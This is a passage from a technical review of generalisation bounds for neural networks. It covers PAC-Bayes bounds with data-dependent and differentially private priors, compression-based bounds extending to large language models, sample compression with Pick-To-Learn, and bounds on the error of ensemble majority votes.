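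kl( R̂₂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P₁) + ln(2√(n − m)/δ) ) / (n − m)

The posterior Q may still depend on all n examples, which a held-out bound does not allow.

Learning the prior from part of the data leaves fewer examples for the bound, which makes its divisor smaller. If the prior uses half the data, the KL divergence has to fall by more than half before the bound improves. If the prior uses 90% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, only 6,000 remain, and the divergence has to fall by more than nine tenths. Ambroladze and colleagues found that splitting the data did not always tighten the bound, but for neural networks it usually tightens it considerably.

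### With and without a learned prior

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained an ordinary network on half of the MNIST training set and centred the prior on its weights. They used dropout, which switches off random units during training, because the prior otherwise overfitted easily. They then started the posterior at the prior, trained it on a PAC-Bayes objective, and computed the bound from the images they had not used to train the prior. For the fully connected network, the KL divergence per example in the bound fell from 0.138 to 0.001.

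Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2020), varying the share of data used to learn the prior. Their bounds kept improving until that share reached about 90%. They also tried to reproduce the 2.3% bound that Rivasplata and colleagues had reported for ten-class MNIST with a random starting point, but got 30.3%, even after corresponding with Rivasplata's group.

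| Dataset and network | Experiment | Data used for the prior | Test error, randomised network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | none | 9.2% | 31.6% |
| | | 50% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | none | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| | | 50% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| MNIST, fully connected | Dziugaite and colleagues | none | 11.6% | 30.3% |
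| | | 70% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 50% | 16.9% | 19.5% |
| | | 70% | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 layers | Dziugaite and colleagues | about 90% | about 20% | about 23% |

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues published no CIFAR-10 result with a random starting point. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) ran the method themselves for *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* and got the figure that people quote for comparison, a bound of 89.9%, which is almost exactly the error of guessing. The learned prior therefore lowered the bound from that level to within two points of the test error, for a network with 13 million parameters.

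The 16.7% figure is probably slightly too low. Putting the reported training error (15.5%) and KL term into the formula above, with the 15,000 remaining images as the divisor, gives at least 17.1%. The published MNIST figures with learned priors show a similar small discrepancy. These discrepancies do not affect the comparison with random priors, but they matter when a competing result is only about a percentage point away.

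### Why data can beat knowledge of the distribution

One might think that a learned prior is only a stand-in for the ideal prior, which someone who knew the data distribution could write down without using any examples. Dziugaite and colleagues showed that this is wrong. They worked with a simpler, linear form of the bound, in which β is a number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q)/β + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2β(1 − β)n )

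For a given training method, the data-free prior that makes this bound smallest on average is the posterior averaged over all possible samples. It is called the oracle prior because computing it requires the true distribution. If the prior may also depend on the first m of the n examples, the best choice is the average posterior given those examples. With a random split, this data-dependent prior gives the tighter bound on average when its expected KL divergence, divided by n − m, is smaller than the oracle prior's divided by n, by a margin of at least ln(1/δ)·m/(n(n − m)). That margin is tiny unless the prior uses nearly all the data.

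One example is a linear classifier trained on 100 examples with 1,000 dimensions of pure noise. Training passes through the data once, and the step size shrinks as 1/t, so the earliest examples put most of the noise into the final weights. That noise differs from sample to sample, so even the oracle prior cannot account for it, and the expected bound with that prior is above 100%. When the prior is learned from the first 24 examples, its centre already contains most of the noise, and the expected bound falls to about 15% or less.

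Dziugaite and colleagues trained neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the standard training method, which updates the weights on small batches) twice from the same initial weights, once on all the data and once on an initial portion, with the same first batches in both runs. The two sets of final weights were closer when the shared portion was larger, which suggests that most of the variability of SGD arises early in training. They centred the posterior on the weights from the full run and the prior on the weights from the partial run. Their best error bound on MNIST was about 11%, against 46% for the best earlier result on SGD-trained networks. The bound became looser when SGD ran to a lower training error, because the extra optimisation moved the weights in ways that the partial run did not predict.

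### Does the PAC-Bayes step add anything?

Lotfi and colleagues object that nearly all of the bound's tightness comes from the learned prior. The prior's centre is a network that was not trained on the second part of the data, so counting its mistakes there and applying Hoeffding's inequality also gives a bound. They did this on CIFAR-10 for several splits and got bounds that matched or beat the published PAC-Bayes ones.

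In Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' experiments, the 15-layer prior learned from 70% of CIFAR-10 had a test error of 14.9% before any further training. If it did about as well on the 15,000 reserved images, a held-out bound at 95% confidence would be about 16%, lower than the 16.7% bound for the trained posterior. On MNIST, the posteriors with the lowest error bounds and their priors had test errors within 0.1 percentage points of each other.

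The second stage of training reduced the test error in some runs, but the bound then got worse. For a nine-layer network with a prior learned from half of CIFAR-10, one training objective reduced the test error from 25.2% to 23.1%, with a bound of 37.3%. Another kept the posterior almost the same as the prior, with a test error of 25.4% and a bound of 29.0%. The held-out bound on the prior would have been about 26%.

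Lotfi and colleagues think the more serious problem is that a bound with a learned prior can leave most of the learning unexplained. The bound constrains only the step from prior to posterior, and nearly all the learning may happen before that step. They found the same tendency in their own method, which gets its bounds by compressing networks. When they used a learned prior, the search for the best bound favoured solutions that barely differed from that prior.

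Dziugaite and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They recommend a held-out bound to anyone who only wants the tightest limit on a classifier's error, but consider it useless for their own aim of understanding SGD. They reply that the important difference is the posterior's dependence on the entire sample. This is a good defence of the 11% result, where the posterior is fixed at the weights that ordinary training reached and cannot move back to the prior. The KL divergence there measures how well the beginning of training predicts the rest. The defence is weaker for posteriors trained on the bound itself, which can stay near the prior and mostly do. Even the 11% result does not explain the first portion of training.

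### Very small samples

*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) studies samples of about 30 to 60 points, where withholding any example from training hurts performance and PAC-Bayes should therefore be most likely to help.

They compared PAC-Bayes with two held-out bounds. The binomial tail bound is the sharpest available when each prediction is either right or wrong. It is the largest true error rate at which the chance of seeing so few mistakes is at least δ. The Chernoff bound, a common and slightly looser substitute, solves kl(R̂‖R) = ln(1/δ)/n for R, where R̂ is the error rate on n held-out examples. When the posterior equals the prior, the KL divergence is zero and the PAC-Bayes bound differs from the Chernoff bound only by an extra ln(2√n)/n on the right-hand side. For a classifier that makes one mistake on 30 fresh examples, with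 δ = 0.05, the binomial tail bound is 14.9%, the Chernoff bound 17.7%, and the PAC-Bayes bound 25.1%. With 15,000 examples the extra term is only 0.0004.

Whether the extra term can be removed has been an open question since 2002. Foong and colleagues proved that, on average over samples, no bound from the usual PAC-Bayes proof can be tighter than the version without the term. In this case, bounds from that proof can therefore at best match the Chernoff bound, and they cannot match the binomial tail bound. They then tested PAC-Bayes under very favourable conditions, on artificial one-dimensional classification tasks where they could optimise both the prior and the formula of the bound over many similar tasks. PAC-Bayes was competitive with the Chernoff bound but looser than the binomial tail bound. They conclude that improving on the best held-out bounds for small samples will require a new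 proof technique.

### Using every example

Splitting the data into one part for learning the prior and another for computing the bound wastes information. A prior learned from 50 examples enters the formula in the same way as one learned from 50,000, and only the second part of the data counts towards the confidence of the result. Seldin, who developed the recursive method with Wu, compares this loss of information to a leaking pipeline.

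Wu and colleagues stop the leak by splitting the risk into two terms. With γ a number that is usually below 1,

R(Q) = [ R(Q) − γ·R(P₁) ] + γ·R(P₁)

The first term is the excess loss of Q over γ times the loss of P₁. Its bound uses P₁ as the prior and only the second part of the data, and γ must not depend on that part. The second term involves the risk of the learned prior P₁, used as a randomised classifier. Because P₁ is also a posterior with respect to an earlier, data-free prior P₀, an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound on R(P₁) can use all n examples, including those P₁ was trained on.

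The excess loss on one example can be −γ, 0, 1 − γ or 1, depending on which of the two classifiers is wrong. The standard kl bound is loose for quantities with more than two values because it does not exploit small variance. Wu and colleagues therefore split the excess loss into binary terms, apply the kl bound to each, and add the results.

The same step can be repeated. If the data are split into four parts, the first-stage bound has a weight of γ³ in the final bound, so when γ is one half, a poor first-stage bound of 40% adds only five percentage points. Each later stage adds an excess term, and the last of these is computed from the last part of the data alone. Wu and colleagues report that their method significantly outperformed earlier ones in their experiments. It also partly answers the objection of Lotfi and colleagues, because the final bound includes the KL divergence between P₁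 and P₀ and so accounts for learning the prior.

### Private priors

Another way to use every example is to learn the prior from the full sample but limit how much it can depend on any one example. Differential privacy, a concept from data protection, formalises this limit. A randomised algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one example in its dataset changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. A relaxed version adds a small constant to this bound.

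The connection to PAC-Bayes runs through a quantity called approximate max-information, written I here. Compare a prior learned from the sample with one learned from a separate sample of the same kind. Any event that has probability p in the separate case has probability at most e^I·p + β in the actual case, where β is a small allowance chosen in advance. Apply this to the event that the PAC-Bayes bound fails. For a separate sample, the theorem can make its probability as small as we like. Making it e^(−I)·δ/2, and setting β = δ/2, keeps the total failure probability below δ. The price is an extra I in the numerator:

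kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + I + ln(4√n/δ) ) / n

Dziugaite and Roy introduced private priors for neural networks in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018). Their guarantee covers only a prior drawn exactly from a certain private distribution, but in practice they approximated that distribution with a noisy form of gradient descent, which reaches it only in the limit. The bounds were also loose. According to Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the tightest MNIST bound was 21%, for a classifier with 12% test error, and a more accurate classifier with 6% error had a bound of 65%.

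Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, closed the gap by proving explicit limits on I for the relaxed forms of privacy that practical training methods satisfy. One such method is DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise to every update. They also improved the limit for strict ε-privacy, reducing its main term to a quarter of its former size, nε²/8. For n = 60,000 and β = 0.025, I is at most about 108 nats when ε = 0.1, but about 7,800 when ε = 1, nearly as much as the KL divergence from a random starting point. Dividing the main term by n leaves ε²/8, so more data does not shrink it unless ε also decreases.

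The MNIST experiment used a fully connected network with 1.2 million parameters. One private prior came from a single pass through the data in separate batches, and the other from repeated passes with randomly drawn batches.

| Prior | Max-information (nats) | Whole complexity term, per example | Training error, randomised network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free | none | 0.136 | 10.4% | 32.5% |
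| DP-SGD, single pass | 1,381 | 0.034 | 16.3% | 27.3% |
| DP-SGD, random batches | 1,224 | 0.025 | 14.4% | 23.3% |

The complexity term (the right side of the inequality) falls by a factor of four to five, and most of what remains is the max-information. Here, training the posterior improved the bounds. The private priors alone had bounds of 33.7% and 24.8%, and further training lowered these by 6.4 and 1.5 points. But the noise that makes the prior private also makes it inaccurate, and the final classifiers make more training errors than the classifier with a data-free prior. Splitting the data gave bounds of about 3% on the same task.

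The gap is wider on CIFAR-10. For networks with 5.9 and 13.2 million parameters, data-free priors gave vacuous bounds and private priors gave bounds of 78.2% and 75.7%. Lampert and colleagues describe these as the first nonvacuous bounds for networks of this size that use neither compression nor a data split and apply to a training algorithm used in practice. The classifiers misclassified 63% and 65% of their training images. A 15-layer network of about the same size has a bound near 17% when its prior comes from a data split. On CIFAR-10, a bound that covers the learning of the prior is therefore currently almost 60 percentage points higher.

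## Bounds from compressing the network

Unlike learned and private priors, the prior in a compression bound does not depend on the data. It favours networks with short descriptions, so there is no need to guess where in weight space training will end, as long as the trained network fits in a small file.

### File size as the complexity term

Suppose someone fixes a code before the data arrive, meaning a rule for writing networks as strings of bits and reading them back. Let L(h) be the number of bits that the code uses for network h. If no string in the code is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1. They can therefore serve as a prior, P(h) = 2^(−L(h)), in which each extra bit halves a network's probability. Then ln(1/P(h)) is L(h)·ln 2, and the union bound with unequal shares gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every network h that the code can express,

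R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (L(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Training and compression may use the data in any way, because only the code has to be fixed in advance. This prior, unlike a Gaussian, gives positive probability to individual networks, so the posterior can be a single network and the guarantee then covers a deterministic classifier.

An ordinary file does not mark its own end, so the code must also record the file's length. In the version that Lotfi and colleagues use, this adds about 2·ln L(h) nats, which is negligible. The ideal code length for a network is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute that length, but the size of any compressed file of the network is an upper limit on it, apart from small overheads.

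A network coded in 3 kilobytes (24,576 bits) has a code length of 17,035 nats. Recording the length and setting δ = 0.05 add another 23. With n = 50,000 training examples, the square-root bound adds √(17,058/100,000), or 41 percentage points, to the training error. The kl inversion gives a tighter bound. If the network makes no training errors, its risk is at most 28.9%, and if it is wrong on 10% of the training examples, its risk is at most 48.3%, compared with 51.3% from the square-root form.

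For a network without training errors, the inverted bound is approximately 1 − 2^(−b), where b is the file size in bits per training example, here 0.49. A label from ten equally common classes takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits to write down, and at b = 3.32 the bound is exactly 90%, the error rate of guessing. The bound therefore beats guessing only if the network's file is shorter than a plain list of the training labels.

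### The first bound on ImageNet

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, derived generalisation guarantees from compression methods that engineers had used for years to fit trained networks on phones. They set most of a trained network's weights to zero (pruning), rounded the rest to a small table of values, and counted the bits needed to store the table, the table entry for each nonzero weight, and the positions of those weights.

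Zhou and colleagues then reduced the network's effective size by using its tolerance to noise, the same property that lowers the KL term in flat regions. They added Gaussian noise to the nonzero weights and used a prior that mixes Gaussians centred on all the networks in the code. The effective size fell from 452 to 350 kilobytes on ImageNet and from 8.1 to 6.2 kilobytes on MNIST. Because of the noise, the guarantee again covers a randomised classifier.

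On MNIST the bound was 46%, much worse than the 21.7% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later reached with a Gaussian prior. On ImageNet, the bound for a MobileNet, a network designed to be small, was 96.5%, while random guessing among the 1,000 classes gives an error of 99.9%. The bound on top-5 error (how often the correct class is not among the five most probable) was 89%. These were the first nonvacuous bounds for ImageNet. The measured errors were much lower, at 35% on the training images for the noisy version of the network and 40% on the validation images for the pruned network.

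The effective size is more than two bits per training image, so the square-root form would give a limit above 120%. Zhou and colleagues used a bound by Catoni that stays close to the kl inversion when the KL divergence is large. They estimated that a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would get a sharp bound if it fitted in 30 kilobytes. The kl inversion gives a limit of about 32% for such a network. Their own network was more than ten times larger.

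### Training a network to be small

Lotfi and colleagues (2022) built the compression into the training. Their method has four steps.

The first is to train in a random subspace. They draw random starting weights θ₀ for the D weights of the network and a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, where d is much smaller than D. Training adjusts only a short vector w of d numbers, and the weights are

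θ = θ₀ + P·w

A random seed fixed in advance regenerates θ₀ and P, so the file needs to contain only w. Harder tasks need a larger d. The best bounds came with d = 1,000 on MNIST, 3,500 on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on CIFAR-100. Multiplying by a full random matrix would be slow, so Lotfi and colleagues built P from much smaller matrices, and the networks trained about as well.

Next, they round each entry of w to one of a few levels, usually seven, and train the levels along with w. Rounding has no useful gradient, so during this stage they pass the gradient through as if the rounding were absent.

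The third step is arithmetic coding, which stores common levels in fewer bits than rare ones. It is lossless, so any loss of accuracy comes from the first two steps. For CIFAR-10, 3,500 entries with seven levels take at most 2.81 bits each, or 9,826 bits. The table of levels and their frequencies adds about 200 bits, for a total of 1.2 kilobytes.

Finally, the file must record any setting, such as d or the learning rate, chosen after looking at the data. The full search covers at most 720 combinations, so recording one takes ten bits.

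| Dataset | Compressed size | Training error implied by the bound | Bound | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 KB | about 4% | 11.6% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | about 32% | 58.2% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | about 63% | 94.6% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 46 KB | about 73% | 93.5% | 99.9% |

Lotfi and colleagues list no test errors for the compressed networks. The training errors in the third column are approximate because they come from running the kl inversion backwards, starting from the bound and the file size. For ImageNet, the paper's text gives a bound of 94.1%, but its results table gives 93.5%.

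The compressed networks are poor classifiers except on MNIST, and the CIFAR-10 guarantee is for a network that makes many more mistakes than the one a practitioner would use. The search over d balances the two parts of the bound, since a larger d than the one selected would lower the training error but increase the size term by more.

Even so, these are by far the best CIFAR-10 bounds in this report that cover all of the learning. Three years later, García-Pérez and colleagues reached 73.8% with a Gaussian posterior. They claimed the first CIFAR-10 bounds without a data-dependent prior, but this is true only among methods that do not use compression. Most of the gain comes from the random subspace. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced it with pruning and kept the other steps, the CIFAR-10 network took up 57.8 kilobytes and the bound was 100%.

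Taking θ₀ from a network trained on ImageNet lowered the bound further, to 35.1% on CIFAR-10 and 81.3% on CIFAR-100. These bounds are valid because θ₀ does not depend on the CIFAR examples, but they cover only the adaptation to CIFAR and not the learning on ImageNet. Learned priors have the same limitation.

### Shuffled labels and shuffled pixels

Lotfi and colleagues tested whether their bound responds to structure in the data. They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one, each with 500,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10 in its original form, with shuffled pixels, and with shuffled labels. On the original data, the convolutional network was more compressible and had the better bound. Shuffling the pixels removed this advantage and made the convolutional network much less compressible, but did not affect the fully connected network, which does not use the arrangement of the pixels.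 With shuffled labels, the bound was 100% for both networks at every subspace dimension.

The result for random labels can be proved. Anyone who has the images can recover the labels by running the network and correcting its mistakes from a list, so the network and the list together encode the labels. Few label lists can be encoded in much less space than they already take up, because there are too few short strings. The fraction that can be shortened by c bits is less than 2^(−c+1). The 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 take up 20.3 kilobytes, so a network that fits random labels perfectly almost certainly needs nearly that much space. As computed above, this is the size at which the bound reaches the error of guessing. For the true labels, the best network and its corrections together took only 8.6 kilobytes.

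Zhou and colleagues also proved that the more a learning method overfits on average, the better its output distinguishes training examples from new ones. The output must therefore contain information about the sample, so it cannot have a short description. But in their experiment, a 56-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 could lose half its weights with almost no loss of training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. Networks trained on random labels deteriorated faster than those trained on true labels only under heavier pruning. Compression evidently has to be aggressive before file size separates learning from memorising.

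### Language models, one document at a time

A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Its usual loss, in bits per token, is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

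Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, had to solve two problems before they could apply the code-length bound. First, the loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the true next token a probability close to zero. They therefore mixed the model's predictions with uniform guessing:

p_smooth = (1 − α)·p + α/V

where V is the vocabulary size and α a small number. No token can then cost more than log₂(V/α) bits. With α = 0.1, the maximum is 18.9 bits, and a token that the model predicted with certainty costs 0.15 bits instead of none. The added term of the bound is multiplied by the range of the loss, so a larger α tightens that term but worsens the predictions. Lotfi and colleagues chose α after training and counted it as part of the model's description.

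The second problem is that the tokens in a text depend on one another. "Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models" therefore treats whole documents as the independent examples, so n is much smaller than the number of tokens. To compress the model enough, the paper introduces SubLoRA, which combines the random subspace with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA writes the change in each large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, and SubLoRA makes the entries of those thin matrices depend on a short vector w.

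With this method, a model with the smallest GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters) had a bound of 12.12 bits per token and a validation loss of 10.53. The same architecture trained normally had a validation loss of 4.35 but a vacuous bound of 70.76. The guarantee therefore applied to a far worse model, which often wrote ungrammatical text. The bits-per-token bounds for larger versions, up to 849 million parameters, were all slightly better, between 11.95 and 12.10. Lotfi and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models find more compressible solutions, but the differences are small and they tuned the settings thoroughly only for the smallest model.

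They also repeated the shuffling test, putting the tokens of each training sequence in random order. The bound on how often the model's first choice of token is wrong became vacuous, but the bound in bits per token did not, probably because a model can still learn which words tend to occur together.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses every token as an example. For a fixed model, let Z_i be the expected loss on token i, given all the tokens before it, minus the loss on the token that occurred. The Z_i are not independent, but each has mean zero given the past, so they form a martingale difference sequence. Azuma's inequality gives such a sequence the same exponential bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives independent variables. The union bound over the code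 then works as before, with the number of tokens m in place of n. For OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, m is 9 billion, and for the Amber dataset it is 1.2 trillion.

With so many examples, the compressed network can be much larger and the bound can still be nonvacuous. Random subspaces became unnecessary, and rounding the weights of an existing model was enough.

| Model | Parameters | How it was made small | Bound, bits per token | Bound, first choice wrong |
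|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, by documents | 124 million | SubLoRA | 12.12 | 96.4% |
| GPT-2, by tokens | 124 million | structured weight matrices | 7.65 | 75.9% |
| GPT-2, by tokens | 124 million | rounding after training | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, by tokens | 774 million | rounding after training | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, by tokens | 7 billion | two bits per weight | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, by tokens | 70 billion | two bits per weight | 6.39 | 58.3% |

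LLaMA2 is a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. Guessing uniformly from its vocabulary gives a loss of 14.97 bits per token. The 70-billion-parameter model predicts text better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but its size gives it a worse bound. At two bits per weight and 1.2 trillion tokens, the size term adds about 6 percentage points to the error bound for the smaller model and 20 for the larger.

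To check whether a bound of 7.6 bits only reflects simple word statistics, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for tables of which token follows which. The best table, which uses one previous token, had a bound of 10.5 bits. Longer contexts made the tables so large that their bounds got worse.

The token-level theorem is narrower than the earlier bounds. It limits the average loss over the contexts in the sample if the next token after each were drawn again, and does not cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that most contexts have many possible continuations, so a model cannot do well on redrawn tokens by memorising the text. They also found that an estimate of this loss correlated at 98% or more with performance on other tasks, but across only four sizes of GPT-2. The guarantee is still weaker than a limit on the loss for new documents.

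### Bounds that improve with scale

Developers usually train larger models on proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter under a widely used rule. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives a sharper martingale inequality that exploits low variation in the loss. As models trained this way grow, the ratio of parameters to tokens stays constant, but the loss varies less from token to token and the information stored per parameter appears to decrease. The bound on the gap between training and true loss therefore shrinks with scale.

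*Requential Coding* (2026) combines that bound with a stronger compression method built on self-generated training data. With 2 billion training tokens, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter, the certified gap fell to 0.26 nats (0.38 bits) at 247 million parameters. By comparison, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model had 17 tokens per parameter, and its size term in the 2024 bound was roughly three bits or more. When an ordinarily trained model was compressed by rounding, the bounds still worsened with scale, so the improvement depends on the compression method.

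*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a network's complexity by the number of active features, drawn from a dictionary of 16,000 to 25,000, instead of the number of parameters. With 200,000 calibration samples, the bounds were 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 for Google's Gemma-2B, compared with 15.62 and 17.97 for random guessing. These bounds are much looser than the token-level bounds but need far less text. With 32,000 samples, the GPT-2 bound was vacuous.

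If the language model is fixed and a developer only searches for the best prompt, the code has to describe only the prompt, which is shorter still. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 take about 312 bits, far fewer than any network needs, but with 100 labelled examples the bound still adds 105 percentage points to the training error. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) identifies this as the reason that bounds for prompts need a more informative prior when examples are scarce.

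### Which model has the guarantee

Apart from the bounds for features and prompts, all these results certify the compressed model. The original network may perform better or worse, and covering it with the theorem would require coding it in full, which gives a vacuous bound. For SubLoRA, the difference between the two models is very large, at six bits per token on validation text. For LLaMA2 it is smaller, since people do use versions with two bits per weight, but *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) rightly points out that the guarantees hold only for these versions. One way to obtain a guarantee for the original is to treat the compressed model as a surrogate and bound how often the two disagree, as *Bound to Disagree* (2026) does.

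### Rebuilding the model from a few examples

One can compress the training set instead of the weights. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) calls this sample compression, as opposed to model compression, which compresses the weights. A learning method is a sample compression scheme if a fixed procedure can rebuild the trained model from a small part of the training set. The standard example is the support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary determined only by the training points nearest to it.

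The basic bound combines a held-out bound with a union bound. Suppose k of the n training examples are enough to rebuild the model. The other n − k examples are not used to rebuild it, so they can serve as a test set. But the method chose the k examples after looking at all n, so the bound must cover every subset of size k that it could have chosen. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, so network size alone does not loosen it.

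Ordinary network training uses every example, so it is not a useful scheme of this kind. Pick-To-Learn, which Paccagnan and colleagues introduced, turns any training method into one. It starts from an initial network, then repeatedly finds the example with the largest loss, adds it to a small set and trains on that set alone. It stops when the network makes no mistakes on the examples outside the set.

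In *Sample Compression Unleashed*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2024) ran Pick-To-Learn on pairs of MNIST digits. To separate 0 from 8, a convolutional network needed about 92 of 10,597 training images. Its test error was 0.25%, compared with 0.22% for the same network trained on all the images. Specifying which images were used, and accounting for the 99% confidence level, takes about 780 bits, which gives a basic bound of 5.0% on the test error.

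A theorem by Campi and Garatti, which Paccagnan and colleagues adapted to Pick-To-Learn, gives a bound of 1.04% for the same network without counting subsets. If the finished network would misclassify a new image, including that image in the data would have changed the selected set. The risk is therefore at most the probability that one more example changes the set. The examples are interchangeable, so this probability should be close to k/n, here 0.87%. *Learning by Compression* (2026) proves that adding a margin of order √(ln n / n) to k/n gives a valid upper limit on the risk for methods with a consistency property called preference. Holding out 1,000 of the images would give about the same bound as the 1.04%, but here the method could select from all of them.

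The theorem requires the loop to run until no mistakes remain, which can be impractical on harder data. Bazinet and colleagues proved a more general bound that allows mistakes and other losses. They used it on DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, to classify product reviews as positive or negative. The loop used 0.8% of the training reviews. The resulting model had a bound of 13.9% and a test error of 5.6%, compared with a test error of 4.2% with ordinary training. The bound does not cover the earlier training on other text that produced the initial network.

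Pick-To-Learn gives weaker bounds when it needs many examples, because the number of possible subsets grows quickly. On ten-class MNIST, it bounded the cross-entropy loss at 0.83, while the PAC-Bayes training method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues gave 0.011. Bazinet and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the selection rule, which picks the hardest examples without regard to the bound, whereas PAC-Bayes training minimises the bound directly. However, Pick-To-Learn returns one fixed network, and computing its guarantee takes a single pass over the data instead of thousands of random draws.

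## From the members' errors to the error of their vote

For an ensemble, a PAC-Bayes bound limits the Gibbs classifier's risk, which is the members' average error. The vote may make far fewer mistakes than an average member or, in bad cases, more, so bounding its error takes one more inequality. For small ensembles, the choice of that inequality matters more than the KL divergence. If the members are ten finished networks and the prior gives each a weight of 1/10, the posterior Q is the list of voting weights, and its KL divergence from the prior is at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, compared with thousands of nats for a posterior over a network's parameters. The members must have been trained on data separate from the examples used to compute the bound.

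### The weight of the wrong members

For a given example, let W be the total weight of the members that label it wrongly. If the vote is wrong, W is at least one half. The winning label has at least as much weight as the correct one, and everyone who voted for it is wrong, so W is at least 1 − W. Therefore

risk of the vote ≤ probability that W ≥ ½

With two classes, the two sides of the inequality are equal if a tie counts as a mistake, as it does below. With more classes, the vote can be right even when W exceeds one half, so the inequality can be loose. It does not apply to ensembles that average probabilities, which can be wrong even when W is small.

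The rest of this section uses the example of ten equally weighted members, each wrong on 5% of inputs in a two-class task. If the members' errors are independent, at least five of them are wrong together on about 0.006% of inputs, or one in 16,000. If the members are identical, the vote is wrong on 5%. A bound on the vote's error has to distinguish these cases without using the full distribution of W.

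### Twice the average error

The simplest bound uses only the mean of W, which is the members' average error R(Q). The quantity 2W is at least 1 whenever W ≥ ½, and it is never negative, so its mean is at least the probability that W ≥ ½:

risk of the vote ≤ 2·R(Q)

This is Markov's inequality. Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021) note in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* that the factor-two bound is so old and basic that Langford and Shawe-Taylor called it "the folk theorem" in 2002. In the example, the bound is 10% whether the members are independent or identical.

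No factor smaller than two works in general. Suppose five of the ten members are all wrong on the same 5% of inputs and the other five are all wrong on a different 5%. Each member has an error of 5%, but the vote is tied on 10% of inputs.

Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, give an exact relation that explains when the factor is too pessimistic. Let a be the average of W over the examples that the vote gets right, and b its average over those that the vote gets wrong. Then R(Q) is a weighted average of a and b, and solving for the vote's risk gives

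risk of the vote = (R(Q) − a) / (b − a)

Since a is at least 0 and b is at least ½, the vote's error is at most 2·R(Q). With independent errors in the example, a is 4.997% and b is 50.4%. Almost all of the members' mistakes fall on inputs that the vote gets right, but they still count toward the factor-two bound. The voting weights alone sometimes allow a smaller factor. With nine equally weighted members, a wrong vote needs at least five wrong members, so b is at least 5/9 and the factor is 1.8.

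### Four times the tandem loss

To reward members for making different mistakes, a bound needs information about pairs. Draw two members independently from the weights. The probability that both are wrong on a given example is W². The average of W² over examples is the tandem loss, T(Q). Since 4W² is also at least 1 whenever W ≥ ½,

risk of the vote ≤ 4·T(Q)

Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020) proved this bound in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*. They call it second-order because it uses the mean of W², while the factor-two bound uses the mean of W.

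In the example with independent errors, the two draws give different members nine times out of ten, and those members are both wrong on 0.25% of inputs. One time in ten the draws give the same member, which is wrong on 5%. The tandem loss is therefore 0.725% and the bound is 2.9%. For identical members the tandem loss is 5% and the bound is 20%, twice the factor-two bound.

The ratio of T(Q) to R(Q) is the probability that a second member is wrong given that the first one is. The tandem bound is tighter than the factor-two bound when this probability is below one half. The probability is 14.5% for the independent members and 100% for the identical ones.

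T(Q) is at least R(Q)², so the tandem bound is at least 4·R(Q)². If the members' average error is 5%, the bound is at least 1%, however many members the ensemble has. If their average error is 40%, the bound is at least 64%, even if the ensemble's vote is always correct.

### The C-bound

The function 4W² is lowest at W = 0, but most examples may have a W somewhat above that. Wu and colleagues shift the low point to an adjustable number μ, which can be any value below ½. The square of (W − μ)/(½ − μ) is still at least 1 whenever W ≥ ½, so

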